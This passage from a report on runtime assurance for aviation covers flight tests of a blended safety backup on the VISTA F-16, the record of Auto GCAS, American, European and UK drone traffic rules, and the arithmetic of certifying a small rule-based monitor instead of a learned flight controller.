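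Singletary and colleagues tested their blending method on VISTA, a modified F-16, between 9 and 20 September 2024 and published the results in 2026. During fourteen tests, the human pilot tried to break the limits.

In one test, the aircraft stayed within its required range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, and the pilot always kept some control. But when the pilot kept pushing against a limit, the aircraft gently rose and fell. Near the limit, the backup gained influence and moved the aircraft away. This returned influence to the pilot, who pushed towards the limit again. Blending had turned the rapid switching described earlier into a slower oscillation. A more forceful backup would have reduced the oscillation, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

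In another test, the system turned the aircraft parallel to a boundary and kept it there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the forbidden side. Later tests combined the boundary with a minimum altitude and a limit on acceleration.

The acceleration limits were 0.2 and 4 times gravity. The system's commands stayed within them, but the measured acceleration went over by fractions of a *g*. In the mathematical model, the aircraft responds to a command with a simple lag, but the real response is more complicated. Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen tests as successes despite the brief excess. It was harmless here, but a similar error in modelling a drone's braking could make the drone stop too close to another. A wider margin or a better model would fix this.

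All the limits were fixed in advance, and avoiding other aircraft is left for future work. Earlier tests of the method used a quadrotor, which is more like a delivery drone. The quadrotor stopped from a speed of more than 100 kilometres an hour without crossing a virtual wall.

### Fighters that avoid the ground

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on American fighters has the best operational record of any system discussed here. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Both pages are undated. Hobbs and Li had already reported 13 pilots saved in 2023, so the total by December 2026 may be higher.

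Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. The Air Force laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system, can prevent 98 per cent of such accidents. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy will install it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's air force will soon have it on its F-16s.

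This record shows that an automatic system can save lives by taking control from an operator in an emergency. Besides the number of saves, a full assessment would need the number of crashes the system failed to prevent, the number of needless interventions and the hours flown.

The record applies only partly to drone traffic because the ground does not move. Engineers can map it before the flight, and rolling level and pulling up is almost always the right response. Another aircraft may climb or turn into the escape path, so no single manoeuvre is right in every encounter. Fighter engineers developed a separate system, Auto ACAS, to avoid collisions in the air.

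The other important difference is the pilot on board, who can override the system, as Defence Blog reports. Auto GCAS mainly protects pilots who have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else. These failures are usually temporary, so a competent pilot can resume control afterwards. A learned controller that flies towards another drone because of a fault in its training may do so again as soon as the backup returns control.

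### American and European rules

A manufacturer that builds a monitor to ASTM F3269, the runtime assurance standard described earlier, still has to satisfy the FAA that the design meets the rules for that aircraft, because publication by ASTM does not by itself make a standard an accepted way to meet the law. For routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, those rules will be Part 108. Its final text is not yet public, so it is unsettled whether following F3269 would be enough.

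The standards for monitoring the wider traffic system were also unfinished when ResilienX did its work. Synborski and Thierry hoped their results would help standards bodies develop ways of complying with FAA requirements. They refer to ASTM standards on detecting other aircraft, exchanging traffic data and reporting the weather, but not to F3269.

D'Apolito and colleagues report that Europe's aviation safety agency emphasizes explainability. If the agency expects the network itself to be explainable, adding a readable monitor will probably not satisfy it.

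### The UK's proposals

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, has proposed requiring a certificate for companies that authorise drone flights, warn drones about airspace boundaries or manage conflicts in flight. The proposal appears in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management Certification Consultation* (2026). The CAA took comments from 5 June to 28 August 2026 and has scheduled the change in the law for 2028.

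The proposals allow fully automated providers, in which nobody would make routine decisions, though a person might supervise the system. These providers would still need a safety management system, contingency plans, a way to report incidents and a safety assessment of every change to their systems. The criteria for that assessment must be explicit, justified and verifiable. Companies that only supply data would have to assess how their service behaves when part of it fails, which partly addresses the problem of faulty position reports.

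Retraining a separation network would presumably count as a change that needs a new assessment. Keeping the monitor unchanged could make this assessment much shorter, but the provider would still have to check whether the new network triggers the monitor more often.

The CAA's *UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Policy Concept* (2026) would also require real-time alerts when a drone leaves its approved airspace, and a way to detect and resolve conflicts. Where automation cannot keep aircraft apart, the provider would need robust procedures and human safeguards. However, the losses of separation in Janisch's simulations suggest that a person may not be an effective safeguard.

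None of the consultation's 24 questions mentions machine learning or explainability. The CAA (2024) had earlier introduced five general principles for AI and written that the hazards and risks of aviation software must be "deeply understood" and appropriately mitigated. The 2026 policy lets providers choose technical standards, as long as they comply with the regulations. A provider could therefore propose a rule-based monitor, but under the proposals this would not necessarily reduce the evidence required for a learned controller.

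The policy also excludes the design and certification of drones, so it would cover a monitor at a service provider but not the onboard monitor that a drone needs to prevent a collision within seconds. The CAA's *UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Concept of Operations* (2026) describes a plan to test traffic services in stages, starting in reserved airspace, and to use the results to shape later rules.

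### Certifying the monitor instead of the controller

The argument for certifying only the monitor and its backup is that they are small and the network is not. The benefit can be large. Let *c* be the number of dangers per flight hour that the learned controller creates, and *q* the share of those dangers that the monitor and backup fail to stop. Then

accident rate = *c* × *q*.

Suppose the regulator again asks for less than one collision in ten million flight hours. If the controller creates a danger once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and backup can fail in at most one of every 10,000 dangers and still meet the target. By the 3/*n* bound, engineers could show this with 30,000 interventions without a failure, whereas testing the controller alone would take 30 million hours without a collision.

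The saving depends on creating dangerous situations deliberately. If one occurs every 1,000 hours in ordinary service, 30,000 would take 30 million hours. NASA's method of flying toward virtual hazards produced ten interventions in the two flights described above. At that rate, 30,000 would take 6,000 flights, so most of the tests would have to be in simulation. A proof could replace many of these tests, but only where its assumptions about the aircraft and the traffic hold.

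The argument against is that other parts of the system still need evidence, including the learned controller, because the accident rate depends on how often it leads to dangerous situations. If retraining raises that rate to one dangerous situation every 10 hours, the accident rate rises a hundredfold, to one in 100,000 hours, even though the monitor has not changed. Showing that dangerous situations occur less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without one. This is far less than 30 million hours, but the engineers may have to repeat the test after each retraining.

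Sensor errors can have an equally large effect. Suppose one danger in 100 comes from a satellite positioning error that also misleads the monitor. Then *q* is at least 1 in 100, even if the monitor passed every test with correct positions. The accident rate is again about one in 100,000 hours. More tests with correct positions would not reveal this problem.

The backup needs its own safety evidence, as the two collisions between verified drones in the Ohio simulation showed. A hover that is safe near a building may be dangerous in a busy corridor.

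Certifying the monitor instead of the learned controller is most convincing for fixed hazards such as buildings and airspace boundaries. For separation in dense traffic, the certificate would have to cover the sensors, the backup controller, the assumptions about other aircraft and a limit on how often the monitor has to override the learned controller, as well as the monitor's short list of rules. Engineers would still not have to explain the network's 15,000 weights.
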